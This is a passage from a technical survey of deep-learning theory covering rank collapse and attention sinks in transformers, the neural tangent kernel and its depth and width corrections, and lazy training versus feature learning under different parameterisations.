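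If tokens are already similar, their scores share a common part that the softmax cancels. Let q be the mean square of a token's entries, and p the mean product of corresponding entries in two different tokens. The critical scale is then

β_c = √(2 / (q(q − p)))

With post-norm, q = 1 and the threshold becomes √(2/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the mean cosine similarity between tokens. The threshold is lowest in the first layer, where ρ is close to zero.

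Below β_c, every token receives nearly the same average, so attention alone causes rank collapse. Above β_c, the tokens stay different, but each one attends to only a few others, determined by the random weights. The sum of squared attention weights is then 1 − β_c/β in the limit of long sequences. At β = 1.8 in the first layer this is 0.21, as if each token attended equally to about five others, however long the sequence. Skip connections can offset the averaging below β_c but cannot correct the concentrated attention above it, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small query and key weights with a sufficiently strong skip connection. At finite length the change is gradual, and they expect it to begin around β_c/2.

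They tested the recommendation on BERT models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories. At β ≈ 0.02, a common software default, 60-layer models trained successfully when the attention skip connection was multiplied by 1.5 or 2, but not at its usual strength of 1. At β = 1.8, training failed at all three strengths. The models in this second test had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause.

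The same theory predicts that query and key gradients vanish below β_c in very long sequences even if the tokens differ, yet models do train there. Giorlandino and Goldt attribute this to gradients that still reach the token vectors through the skip connections, so the first updates break the symmetrical arrangement that the calculation assumes. The theory also fits language models less exactly than BERT. Early tokens in a language model can attend to only a few others, so only later tokens collapse as the theory predicts. A model whose attention logits start small can also saturate later if they grow during training.

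### The dispute over LayerNorm

Wu and colleagues showed that LayerNorm can affect rank collapse because it rescales each token by its own factor. Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role. They treated it as one more matrix applied to every token, and multiplying by a matrix cannot increase the rank.

In the paper's simplest example, there are two tokens with two entries each, and the second token always gives equal weight to itself and the first. The value matrix turns (a, b) into (a, b + 2a). The first token starts at (0, 1) and stays there. If the second is at (−0.5, −0.87), averaging gives (−0.25, 0.07), which the value matrix turns into (−0.25, −0.43). This is half the second token's original vector, so normalisation restores its length and the token stays where it was. Without normalisation, the second token would shrink and then drift to the first.

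Wu and colleagues proved that many such arrangements exist, with any rank from one to full. They also proved that tokens converge exponentially even with LayerNorm if the value matrices are orthogonal and the inputs meet certain conditions. In simulations, only a fairly small range of inputs led to the arrangements that keep tokens apart. LayerNorm can therefore prevent collapse with suitable value matrices, but does not guarantee it.

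Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proved that LayerNorm leaves the exact rank unchanged under mild conditions, and concluded that it neither causes nor mitigates collapse. That conclusion goes too far, because exact rank doesn't measure how similar the rows are. A matrix with singular values of 1 and 10⁻⁹ has rank two, although its rows are almost identical in practice, and LayerNorm can change the ratio of the singular values by rescaling individual rows. Cirrincione also proved that adding a residual connection to attention increases the exact rank for almost every input that lacks full rank. This is compatible with the growing cosine similarity that Noci and colleagues calculated, since rows can become more similar even as the exact rank increases.

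### Collapse and recovery in trained networks

These theorems mostly concern random or specially chosen weights. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) caused rank collapse partway through training and tried to reverse it. They used pre-norm language models of width 128 with 12 or 24 blocks (9 to 11 million parameters) and multiplied the skip path of every attention and feed-forward sublayer by a factor α. After 1,500 normal steps, they lowered α from 1 to 0.02 over another 1,500.

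The stable rank of the last block fell below 1.5. In the main experiment, the collapsed networks had losses between 7.55 and 7.63 when they were saved, close to the 7.64 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Healthy networks had losses 1.7 to 1.9 lower. Eighteen collapses stabilized across the main experiment and a replication, and none reversed in 4,000 further steps with α kept at 0.02.

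Hofmann and Mäder then added terms to the loss that reward a higher stable rank. The gradient of one term fades as the rank approaches 1, while that of the other, a hinge, stays the same size. Neither term repaired any network. The hinge's gradient was about 9 per cent as large as that of the original loss, or 31 per cent in a stronger version, but it reached mainly the blocks near the input, and the blocks near the output merged the tokens again. The query and key weights received almost no gradient from the original loss. In 17 of the 18 networks, this gradient was below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues derived this effect for random weights.

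Gradually restoring the skip connection, by raising α back to 1, brought all 18 networks back to at least half of the healthy stable rank. In a separate test that set α to 1 at once, the query and key gradients rose by a factor of about ten million or more before any weight had changed.

The networks needed a much stronger skip connection to recover than the one at which they had begun to collapse, an effect called hysteresis. They collapsed at an α of 0.02 to 0.03. When α was gradually restored, the 24-block networks recovered only at 1, and the 12-block networks at values between 0.25 and 1. An immediate jump to 0.1 rescued only 7 of the 18 networks, although all of them had been healthy at 0.1 while α was being lowered. An immediate jump to 0.3 rescued 8 of the 10 deeper networks, but none recovered when the jump was delayed by 500 or more steps.

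In the 42 runs that regained their rank after the skip connection was restored, the loss did not fully recover. It ended 0.21 to 0.56 above that of healthy networks at the same step. Lost training time may explain part of this gap.

Such networks were also hard to collapse in this experiment. At α = 0.03, the 12-block networks kept their rank. With the skip connection intact, neither extreme weight decay nor initial weights up to 16 times larger caused a lasting collapse in 24 runs. A 200-step burst at 16 times the normal learning rate lowered the rank of eight networks, but query and key gradients continued to flow, and all eight regained their rank without intervention. Their losses still ended 0.86 to 1.04 above those of networks trained without the burst, so recovered rank is poor evidence that a network's performance has recovered.

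### Attention sinks

Many heads in trained language models put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect deep models from over-mixing, the excessive averaging that causes both rank collapse and representational collapse. In a head they examined in Gemma 7B, the marker's value vector was very short, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream when it attended to the marker.

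To test this, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the marker. Their account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46 per cent of heads in the 8B model gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks barely formed with training sequences of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones, while the final losses were similar.

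A model that has always seen the marker in first position learns to depend on it, and removing the marker from one such model raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Other functions of a sink would produce the same dependence, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Models trained without a marker used the first ordinary token as a sink, which supports the view that the position matters more than the marker.

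Other explanations of attention sinks don't depend on a danger of collapse. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that a sink is necessary for certain tasks in which a head should act only after a trigger. These accounts are compatible with Barbero's, because a head that does nothing also doesn't mix tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that a head preserves the differences between tokens when it writes the same vector to all of them. A rank-one head output therefore doesn't by itself show that the tokens are merging.

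### Partial collapse in large language models

A complete collapse in a language model's last layer would be obvious, because the output head would make the same prediction at every position and the loss would be near the word-frequency level that Hofmann and Mäder observed. Any collapse in models in use must therefore be partial.

Wu and colleagues measured token representations in trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. The representations kept full rank, with the smallest singular value well above zero, but their cosine similarities rose from layer to layer, so they gathered in a narrow cone. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports a similar trend in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, where the covariance between tokens generally grew with depth and effective rank fell or stayed low in the deeper layers. This matters for search systems that compare texts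 using these representations directly.

Other models lose rank in their middle layers. In the baseline model of *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), an entropy computed from the singular values dropped almost to zero there, which the paper interprets as a collapse of the token representations. A single unusually long token vector could also cause this drop. If one token's vector is 1,000 times as long as those of 999 others, the stable rank without centring is about 1.001, even if the others are all at right angles to one another. According to *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026), earlier research attributes both these dips and attention sinks to massive activations in the residual stream. Measuring the rank again without the outlying tokens would distinguish between the two explanations.

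Low rank can also accompany successful learning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked RankMe, a form of effective rank, while small transformers learned eight tasks. RankMe fell most in the layers nearest the output. After a model had learned a task, RankMe recovered in the middle layers but stayed low in the last layer.

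## The neural tangent kernel

When a network represents two inputs by nearly the same features, gradient descent has trouble giving them different outputs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this difficulty. Its entries describe how much a training step on one input changes the output for another, and its eigenvalues determine how large a step can be and how many steps training needs. In a very wide network, the kernel depends only on the architecture and the variances of the initial weights, so one can calculate these limits before training starts.

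### How outputs move under gradient descent

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, taken here to be a single number, and let ∇f(x) be the vector of its derivatives with respect to all the parameters. The kernel is the dot product of two such vectors:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to w is x, so Θ(x, x′) = x·x′. In a neural network the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel is random at initialisation and can change during training.

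Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors over m training inputs, with errors rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ. Its gradient is the sum of rⱼ∇f(xⱼ), and a step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −η times that sum. If the step is small, the output for any input x changes by the dot product of ∇f(x) with this movement:

change in f(x) ≈ −η (Θ(x, x₁) r₁ + Θ(x, x₂) r₂ + … + Θ(x, xₘ) rₘ)

The errors on the m training inputs form a vector r, and the kernel values between those inputs form an m × m matrix Θ. One step turns r into (I − ηΘ)r. As long as Θ stays constant, the errors along different eigenvectors of Θ evolve independently, and each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ.

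If ηλ is above 2, this factor is below −1, and the error grows while switching sign at every step. Training is therefore stable only if η is below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. (In a model that is exactly linear in its parameters, λ_max is also the sharpness of the loss.) This limit slows learning in directions with small eigenvalues. With η = 1/λ_max, the slowest direction loses only a fraction λ_min/λ_max of its error per step, so shrinking that error by a factor of e takes roughly λ_max/λ_min steps, which is the condition number.

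### Two similar inputs

Suppose two training inputs have the kernel matrix [[1, c], [c, 1]], where c measures how similar their gradients are. The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + c and corresponds to the average of the two errors. The eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − c and corresponds to their difference.

| c | Eigenvalues | Condition number | Steps to cut the error in the difference tenfold |
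|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 19 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 and 0.01 | 199 | 457 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 and 0.001 | 1,999 | 4,602 |

The last column assumes η = 1/λ_max. A rate close to the stability limit would at best halve these numbers.

Suppose the targets are 3 and 1, both outputs start at 0, and c = 0.99. After one step the outputs are 2.005 and 1.995, so the network has learned the average of the targets. It needs about 457 more steps to reach 2.9 and 1.1. A developer who stopped early would have seen the loss fall sharply and then almost level off, but the network would still give both inputs nearly the same output.

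### The infinite-width theorem

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at initialisation converges to a function of the two inputs that is the same for every random draw of the weights. In this limit the kernel also stays constant during training, so the formulas above hold for the whole run.

The proof covers fully connected networks of fixed depth with a smooth nonlinearity. The initial weights are random with variance 1, and each layer divides its weighted sums by √n. This gives the same initial function as the usual weights of variance 1/n, but different training steps. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, for a bounded time.

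*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to steps of finite size. It assumes squared loss, hidden layers of equal width n, a limiting kernel with λ_min above zero, and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max). Under these conditions, the network's outputs stay within order 1/√n of those of its linearisation, which is the first-order expansion of f around the initial parameters. The result also holds for weights of variance 1/n if the learning rate is proportional to 1/n. Since every eigenvalue of the kernel is positive, a wide enough network eventually fits its training data, and the kernel's condition number determines how long that takes.

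The kernel hardly changes during training because a wide network has so many weights that each needs to move only slightly. In the parameterisation of Jacot and colleagues, the derivative of the output with respect to one hidden weight has size about 1/n, where n is the width. A layer has n² such weights, so if each moves by about 1/n in the direction of its derivative, the output changes by about n² × 1/n × 1/n = 1. A hidden unit's sum changes by only about 1/√n, because the changes to its n incoming weights add up to about 1 and the layer then divides by √n. At width 10,000, each weight moves by about 0.0001 and each hidden unit by about 0.01, while the output moves by 1. The gradients depend on the hidden activations and the slopes of the nonlinearity, so they hardly change either, and the kernel stays nearly the same.

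St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object that a layer's total movement does not vanish, even though each unit's movement does. The objection is correct, since by the estimate above, n units that each move by 1/√n change the activation vector by a length of about 1. But this change is small relative to the vector's own length, which is about √n.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the kernel changed during training in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images. As the width n grew, the relative change shrank roughly like 1/n, faster than the proven bound of 1/√n. The random difference between a finite network's initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel shrinks only like 1/√n, so the network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did.

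They also trained a convolutional residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its loss and accuracy closely followed those of its linearisation. But they chose learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow, and the agreement worsened as the dataset grew. These tests confirm the theorem under its own conditions, but do not establish that networks trained at practical learning rates behave the same way.

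### From signal propagation to the kernel

Jacot and colleagues also derived a formula that builds the infinite-width kernel one layer at a time. In the notation of signal propagation, it is

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = χ(x, x′) Θₗ(x, x′) + qₗ₊₁(x, x′)

Here qₗ₊₁(x, x′) is the covariance of the two inputs' pre-activations at layer l + 1, and χ(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)], where u and u′ are their pre-activations at layer l. When x = x′, χ(x, x′) is the χ that separates the ordered and chaotic phases. The first term comes from training all the layers below the newest one, whose effect passes through one more layer to reach the output. The last term comes from training the newest layer.

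Once the variance has settled at q*, the kernel of an input with itself is a geometric series:

Θ_L(x, x) = q* (1 + χ + χ² + … + χ^(L−1))

At χ = 0.9 this sum never exceeds 10q*, however deep the network is, and the last ten layers contribute about two thirds of that limit. At χ = 1 every layer contributes equally, and the sum is Lq*. At χ = 1.1 the sum grows exponentially with depth, and the layers nearest the input contribute most of it.

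The kernel between different inputs depends on how similar their representations become. In the ordered phase, all inputs converge to the same representation, so qₗ(x, x′) tends to q* and χ(x, x′) tends to χ. The off-diagonal entries then approach the diagonal ones, as in the two-input example with c → 1. In the chaotic phase, χ(x, x′) settles below 1 for different inputs, so their kernel entries stay finite while the diagonal entries grow, and c tends to 0.

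On the critical line, the representations of different inputs still converge, but slowly. For ReLU, the angle between two inputs after l layers is about 3π/l, which makes χ(x, x′) about 1 − 3/l. If the covariance is set to 1 and the off-diagonal kernel entry grows like al, the recursion requires a(l + 1) = al − 3a + 1, so a = 1/4. The diagonal entry is l, so the ratio c tends to 1/4, even though the correlation between the features tends to 1. For two inputs, the kernel's condition number is then only 5/3. A critical network can still fit the difference between inputs whose final features are nearly parallel, because the early layers, where the inputs still differ, also contribute to the kernel.

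### Trainability and generalisation

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how the kernel matrix of m training inputs changes with depth L in each phase. For tanh and similar nonlinearities they found:

| | Ordered, χ < 1 | Critical, χ = 1 | Chaotic, χ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stable learning rate | Roughly constant | Falls like 1/L | Falls like 1/χ^L |
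| Condition number | Grows like 1/(Lχ^L) | Tends to (m + 2)/2 | Tends to 1 |
| Expected predictions for new inputs | Still depend on the data | Shrink like 1/L | Shrink exponentially |

In the ordered phase, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with depth. At χ = 0.9, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies the kernel's condition number by about 97. This growth limits how deep a trainable network can be, with the same depth scale ξ as in signal propagation.

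The exact threshold fits less well. Schoenholz and colleagues described the limit as about 6ξ for both short and long training, but if the number of steps were the only obstacle, training ten times as long should extend the trainable depth by about 2.3ξ layers.

In chaotic networks, by contrast, the kernel matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, so every error shrinks at the same rate and the network fits its training data easily. But a training step on one input then has almost no effect on the output for any other, so the network memorises its examples without generalising to new ones. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions.

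On the critical line the condition number stops growing with depth. For 1,000 training inputs it tends to 501, because the kernel has one large eigenvalue, corresponding to the average error across the inputs, and the rest are equal. Predictions for new inputs shrink only as 1/L with depth L, which helps explain how critically initialised convolutional networks with thousands of layers could still generalise. Without pooling, the kernel of a very deep convolutional network becomes almost identical to that of a fully connected one. This explains an earlier observation that the test accuracy of such networks fell towards the fully connected level as depth increased.

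Xiao and colleagues tested the phases by training finite-width convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. They set the learning rate for each combination to a tenth of its theoretical maximum. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10 per cent test accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, while generalisation improved. Both boundaries matched the predicted depth scales.

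A separate test on 10-layer networks with varying weight variance supported the link between the kernel and the largest usable learning rate. The constant is less certain, because Xiao and colleagues define the theoretical limit as 2/λ_max but report that training failed above twice that value and describe this as the predicted result.

Small changes to the architecture can alter the condition number considerably. Averaging over d image positions before the output multiplies it by about d in the ordered phase and on the critical line. A single dropout layer before the output lowers the condition number by acting like a constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, so it can stay finite as depth grows, even in the ordered phase.

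### Residual connections and kernels of 300 layers

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how quickly the kernel loses its dependence on the data. Away from the critical line, the entries for different inputs approach a constant exponentially fast as the depth L grows. On the line, the kernel divided by L approaches its uninformative limit more slowly, at a rate of order (log L)/L.

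Hayou and colleagues conclude that the kernel matrix becomes degenerate in both the ordered and the chaotic phase, but their bound covers only pairs of different inputs, not the diagonal entries. In the chaotic phase the diagonal entries keep growing, so the matrix is easy to invert, as Xiao and colleagues found, but the network fails to generalise.

With residual connections and ReLU, the kernel loses information at a rate of (log L)/L for any weight variance, where L is the number of layers, so the initialisation no longer has to be exactly critical. But the size of the kernel grows exponentially with depth, roughly like L × 2^(L−1) when σ_w² = 2, which is about 16 billion at 30 layers. Multiplying the l-th branch by 1/√l reduces this growth to L², or 900 at 30 layers. It also slows the loss of information to 1/log L. Going from 30 to 300 layers shrinks (log L)/L about sixfold, but 1/log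 L by only 40 per cent.

Hayou and colleagues then compared the infinite-width kernel's predictions with those of real networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain rule applied to batches. The table gives test accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, with critical initialisation for the networks without residual connections:

| Network | Kernel, 3 layers | Kernel, 30 | Kernel, 300 | SGD, 3 layers | SGD, 30 | SGD, 300 |
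|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU | 96.6 | 97.0 | chance | 97.1 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| Fully connected, tanh | 95.3 | 97.3 | chance | 97.2 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 97.1 | 98.6 | chance | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Residual | 96.7 | chance | chance | 97.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Residual, scaled branches | – | 97.0 | chance | – | 98.3 | 98.4 |

The kernel predictions used only 10,000 training images, so the small differences at 3 and 30 layers mean little. At 300 layers the kernel failed completely while every real network did well, so a fixed infinite-width kernel cannot explain how those networks learned.

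The kernel's poor performance is less clearly explained. A 1/L shrinkage of the predictions should not by itself reduce accuracy to chance, because dividing all ten outputs by the same number does not change which one is largest. Rounding error or unequal class sizes may have outweighed the small differences that remained. Numerical problems would also explain why the plain residual network's kernel failed at 30 layers, although it loses information no faster than the fully connected network's kernel.

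With an ordered initialisation, both methods failed on 30-layer networks without residual connections. That test was extreme, since its σ_w² of 0.01 makes each ReLU layer shrink squared differences about 200-fold. The residual networks trained by SGD were unaffected. Scaling the branches also raised the accuracy of a 104-layer network trained by SGD on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, from 74.8 to 76.1 per cent. Hayou and colleagues do not know whether the kernel is the reason for this improvement.

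It is also unusual to take depth to infinity while keeping the dataset fixed. St-Arnaud and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps a useful, data-dependent output if its depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset. An uninformative kernel at infinite depth therefore does not rule out kernel predictions for networks of moderate depth trained on large datasets.

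### Random kernels in deep, narrow networks

The infinite-width theorem keeps the depth L fixed while the width n goes to infinity, so L/n tends to zero. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed what happens to ReLU networks with critical initialisation when it does not. The mean of Θ(x, x) is exactly proportional to depth and doesn't depend on width. Its spread does:

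E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≈ exp(5L/n)

up to constant factors. The ratio would be 1 if every random network had the same kernel.

The 5 in exp(5L/n) comes from the variance, about 5/n, of the random gain each layer applies to a signal's squared length. Θ(x, x) is a sum over layers of squared activations times squared gradients, so over L layers the same gains multiply its mean square by (1 + 5/n)^L, or about exp(5L/n).

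Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, derived the ratio exactly for the limit in which depth and width grow together. When the input is small compared with the hidden layers, their formula gives the following values on the critical line, and the same ones in the chaotic phase:

| L/n | Depth at width 1,000 | E[Θ²]/E[Θ]² | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
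|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 56 | 7.4 |

The formulas closely matched results from networks of width 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random initialisations of each. When L/n is near 1, the largest stable learning rate can therefore vary greatly between two networks that differ only in their random seed.

The kernel also stops being constant. Hanin and Nica proved that the first training step on a single input changes Θ(x, x), relative to its mean, by an amount of order (L²/(n n₀)) exp(5L/n), where n₀ is the size of the input. With n and n₀ both 1,000, going from 10 to 100 layers increases this expression about 160-fold. They take this as a sign that deep networks can learn features even under the scaling that keeps the kernel constant in shallow ones. Because a large L/n also makes training unstable, they conjecture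 that there is a useful range where L/n is small but not zero.

In the ordered phase the kernel stays nearly deterministic at any L/n, and Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that the first training step leaves it unchanged in the limit. This is because only the last few layers contribute to the kernel, so the random gains cannot compound with depth. Infinite-width theory is therefore most reliable for deep networks in the phase where they are hardest to train. The earlier *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that in the chaotic phase, by contrast, only networks with L/n close to zero behaved as the theory predicts.

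The result for the first step does not extend to a whole training run. Seleznova and Kutyniok used Adam to train networks with 20 layers of 300 units on MNIST, and the kernel changed substantially even with an ordered initialisation. Its values for pairs of images from the same class rose relative to those for pairs from different classes. A fixed kernel cannot do this because it does not depend on the labels.

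Making later layers wider can keep a deep network close to its infinite-width limit. Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, proved that at critical initialisation the width of layer k only needs to grow like k², and they argue that this growth is also necessary. The tenth layer would then be 100 times as wide as the first. Under this growth, the sum of the reciprocals of the widths, which replaces L/n when widths are unequal, stays below 1.65 divided by the width of the first layer, regardless of depth.

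For networks of ordinary shape, one can instead correct the infinite-width theory. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) expands a trained network's predictions in powers of 1/n and finds that the leading corrections are proportional to the depth-to-width ratio L/n. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) computes the first corrections to the kernel's statistics at initialisation. In the paper's tests, the corrected values matched those of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. The paper also shows that the critical weight variance derived for infinite width still prevents the kernel's statistics from growing exponentially with depth when the width is finite.

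St-Arnaud and colleagues note that networks in practice normally have a small ratio of depth to width. In a plain ReLU network, ratios like those of the K2-Horizon models would make Θ(x, x) vary by roughly 20 to 25 per cent between random seeds, so depth alone would not make the kernel differ greatly from its infinite-width limit. The theorem also requires hidden units to change less and less during training as width grows. Whether they do depends on how the learning rate and the initial weights scale with width.

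## Lazy training and feature learning as width grows

A wide network with a fixed kernel is easy to analyse, but its hidden features stay close to their random initial values. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Any smooth model behaves like its linearisation for the first few steps, but a lazy model does so throughout training, so its loss falls a long way while the derivatives of its outputs hardly change. In feature learning, the hidden features change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the network grows. Laziness is a degenerate failure, since the loss curve can look normal.

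### Laziness as a matter of scale

A model with a single parameter w can be lazy. Suppose its output is f = α(w² − 1), with w = 1 at the start and a target of 1. The output starts at 0, and its slope with respect to w is 2αw. To reach the target, w must grow to √(1 + 1/α), so the slope grows by the same factor.

| α | Final w | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 4.9% |
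| 1,000 | 1.0005 | 0.05% |

With a large α, a tiny movement of w is enough to fit the target, so the model never moves far enough for its curvature to matter. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy if

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1. In the example κ is 1/(2α), which is close to the relative change in slope once α is large. They prove that almost any smooth model with an initial output of zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant.

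Width can have the same effect as a large α. Take a network with one hidden layer that adds up the contributions of n random units and multiplies the sum by s. Chizat and colleagues bound κ by a multiple of 1/√n + 1/(ns). If s = 1/√n, which keeps the initial output at a constant size, both terms vanish as n grows and the network becomes lazy. If s = 1/n, the second term stays at 1, and the network can keep learning features at any width.

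### One SGD step in the standard parameterisation

A parameterisation is a rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with network size. In the standard parameterisation (SP), the initial weights have variance 1/n and all layers share one learning rate. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) showed what goes wrong with SP by following a single step of SGD.

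Their example has two hidden layers and no nonlinearity. The first layer's features are h, the second layer's are g = Wh, and the output is f = V·g. The entries of h have size about 1 and those of V about 1/√n. Suppose SGD updates only W. The gradient for the weight from unit j to unit i is Vᵢhⱼ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is about 1. A step with learning rate η therefore has two effects, up to sign:

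change in gᵢ ≈ η Vᵢ (h·h) ≈ η√n

change in f ≈ η (V·V)(h·h) ≈ ηn

The dot product h·h is a sum of n squares, so it is about n, and V·V is about 1. The output moves √n times as far as any one feature because every feature moves in the direction that its own output weight favours. At width 10,000 this gives:

| Learning rate | Change in each feature | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
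| 1/√n = 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

No row has a change of about 1 in both columns. A constant learning rate makes the output grow in proportion to width. A rate of 1/n prevents this, but the network then fits its data through 10,000 coordinated changes of 0.01, each too small to alter what a unit responds to.

If SGD also trains V, the change in the output has three parts: the initial output weights times the change in features, the change in output weights times the initial features, and the product of the two changes. In the lazy limit, the first two are of order 1 and the third vanishes. The changes in the two layers then only add, and the model reduces to its first-order expansion around the initial weights.

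Yang and Hu proved the general version for perceptrons of any fixed depth. In SP, the SGD learning rate can be at most order 1/n for the output to stay bounded, and at that rate the infinitely wide network is a kernel method. They also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, and the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/n, as predicted.

### One Adam step

Under SGD, the small output weights shrink the gradient that reaches a hidden layer. Adam normalises its steps, which removes this shrinkage, so a fully aligned step moves a hidden unit's sum by ηn, where η is the learning rate and n is the width. At a learning rate of 0.001, the sum moves by about 0.26 at width 256 and 8.2 at width 8,192, compared with an initial size of about 1. The same learning rate would therefore adjust the small network's features gently but overwrite the large network's in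 one step.

Lowering the learning rate in proportion to 1/n keeps the features moving by about the same amount as width grows. But n features that each move by about 1 in a favourable direction can shift the output by about √n, or 90 at width 8,192. A rate of order 1/n^1.5 would keep this shift from growing with width, but each feature would then move by only 1/√n, as in the lazy case of SGD. Changing the optimiser therefore changes the safe learning rates but does not remove the conflict between the hidden layers and the output.

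### Yang and Hu's dichotomy

The conflict might be peculiar to SP, so Yang and Hu classified a whole family of alternatives, which they call abc-parameterisations. Each has three kinds of exponent:

- The network uses the matrix W = n^(−a) w, where w holds the trained numbers.
- The initial entries of w have variance n^(−2b).
- The SGD learning rate is η n^(−c), where η does not depend on width.

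The exponents a and b can differ between layers, while c is the same for all. Raising every a by θ while lowering every b by θ and c by 2θ leaves the whole course of training unchanged. This equivalence makes it easy to compare SP at a learning rate of 1/n with the parameterisation that Jacot and colleagues used for the neural tangent kernel. After such a shift, the two differ only in the first layer, which learns n times as fast in the neural tangent parameterisation.

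A parameterisation is stable if activations start at a constant size and neither they nor the output grow with n during training. It is trivial if the output doesn't change at all in the limit. Yang and Hu define an exponent r such that the last hidden layer's features move by about n^(−r). They proved that every stable, non-trivial parameterisation falls into exactly one of two classes:

- If r = 0, the network learns features.
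- If r > 0, training is kernel gradient descent, in which each step changes the output by a fixed kernel times the derivative of the loss.

In SP, r = c − ½ as long as c is at least ½. Feature learning requires c = ½ and a bounded output requires c ≥ 1, so no value of c gives SP both. One way to get both is to divide the output by √n, which is part of the maximal update parameterisation.

The definition of a kernel method doesn't mention features, so the dichotomy has to be proved. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer in which only the first layer trains belongs to both classes. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. It also assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, where a nonlinear "operator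 regime" replaces the kernel class.

The conflict also arises without backpropagation. In predictive coding, an alternative training method, units first adjust their activities to reduce local errors, and then the weights change. In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved for linear networks that predictive coding allows exactly the same stable, feature-learning parameterisations as backpropagation, and that the networks' outputs also explode with width in SP.

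### Pretraining with a fixed kernel

Laziness matters most in transfer learning, where developers train a model on one task and then use it for others. In the simplest version, they freeze the pretrained features and train a new output layer on them. The result depends on the features only through the dot products between the feature vectors of different inputs. In the kernel limit, pretraining doesn't change these dot products, so the new layer learns exactly what it would have learned from a random network. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining is equally useless in this limit when developers fine-tune the whole network. *Tensor Programs IVb* extends this conclusion to adaptive optimisers.

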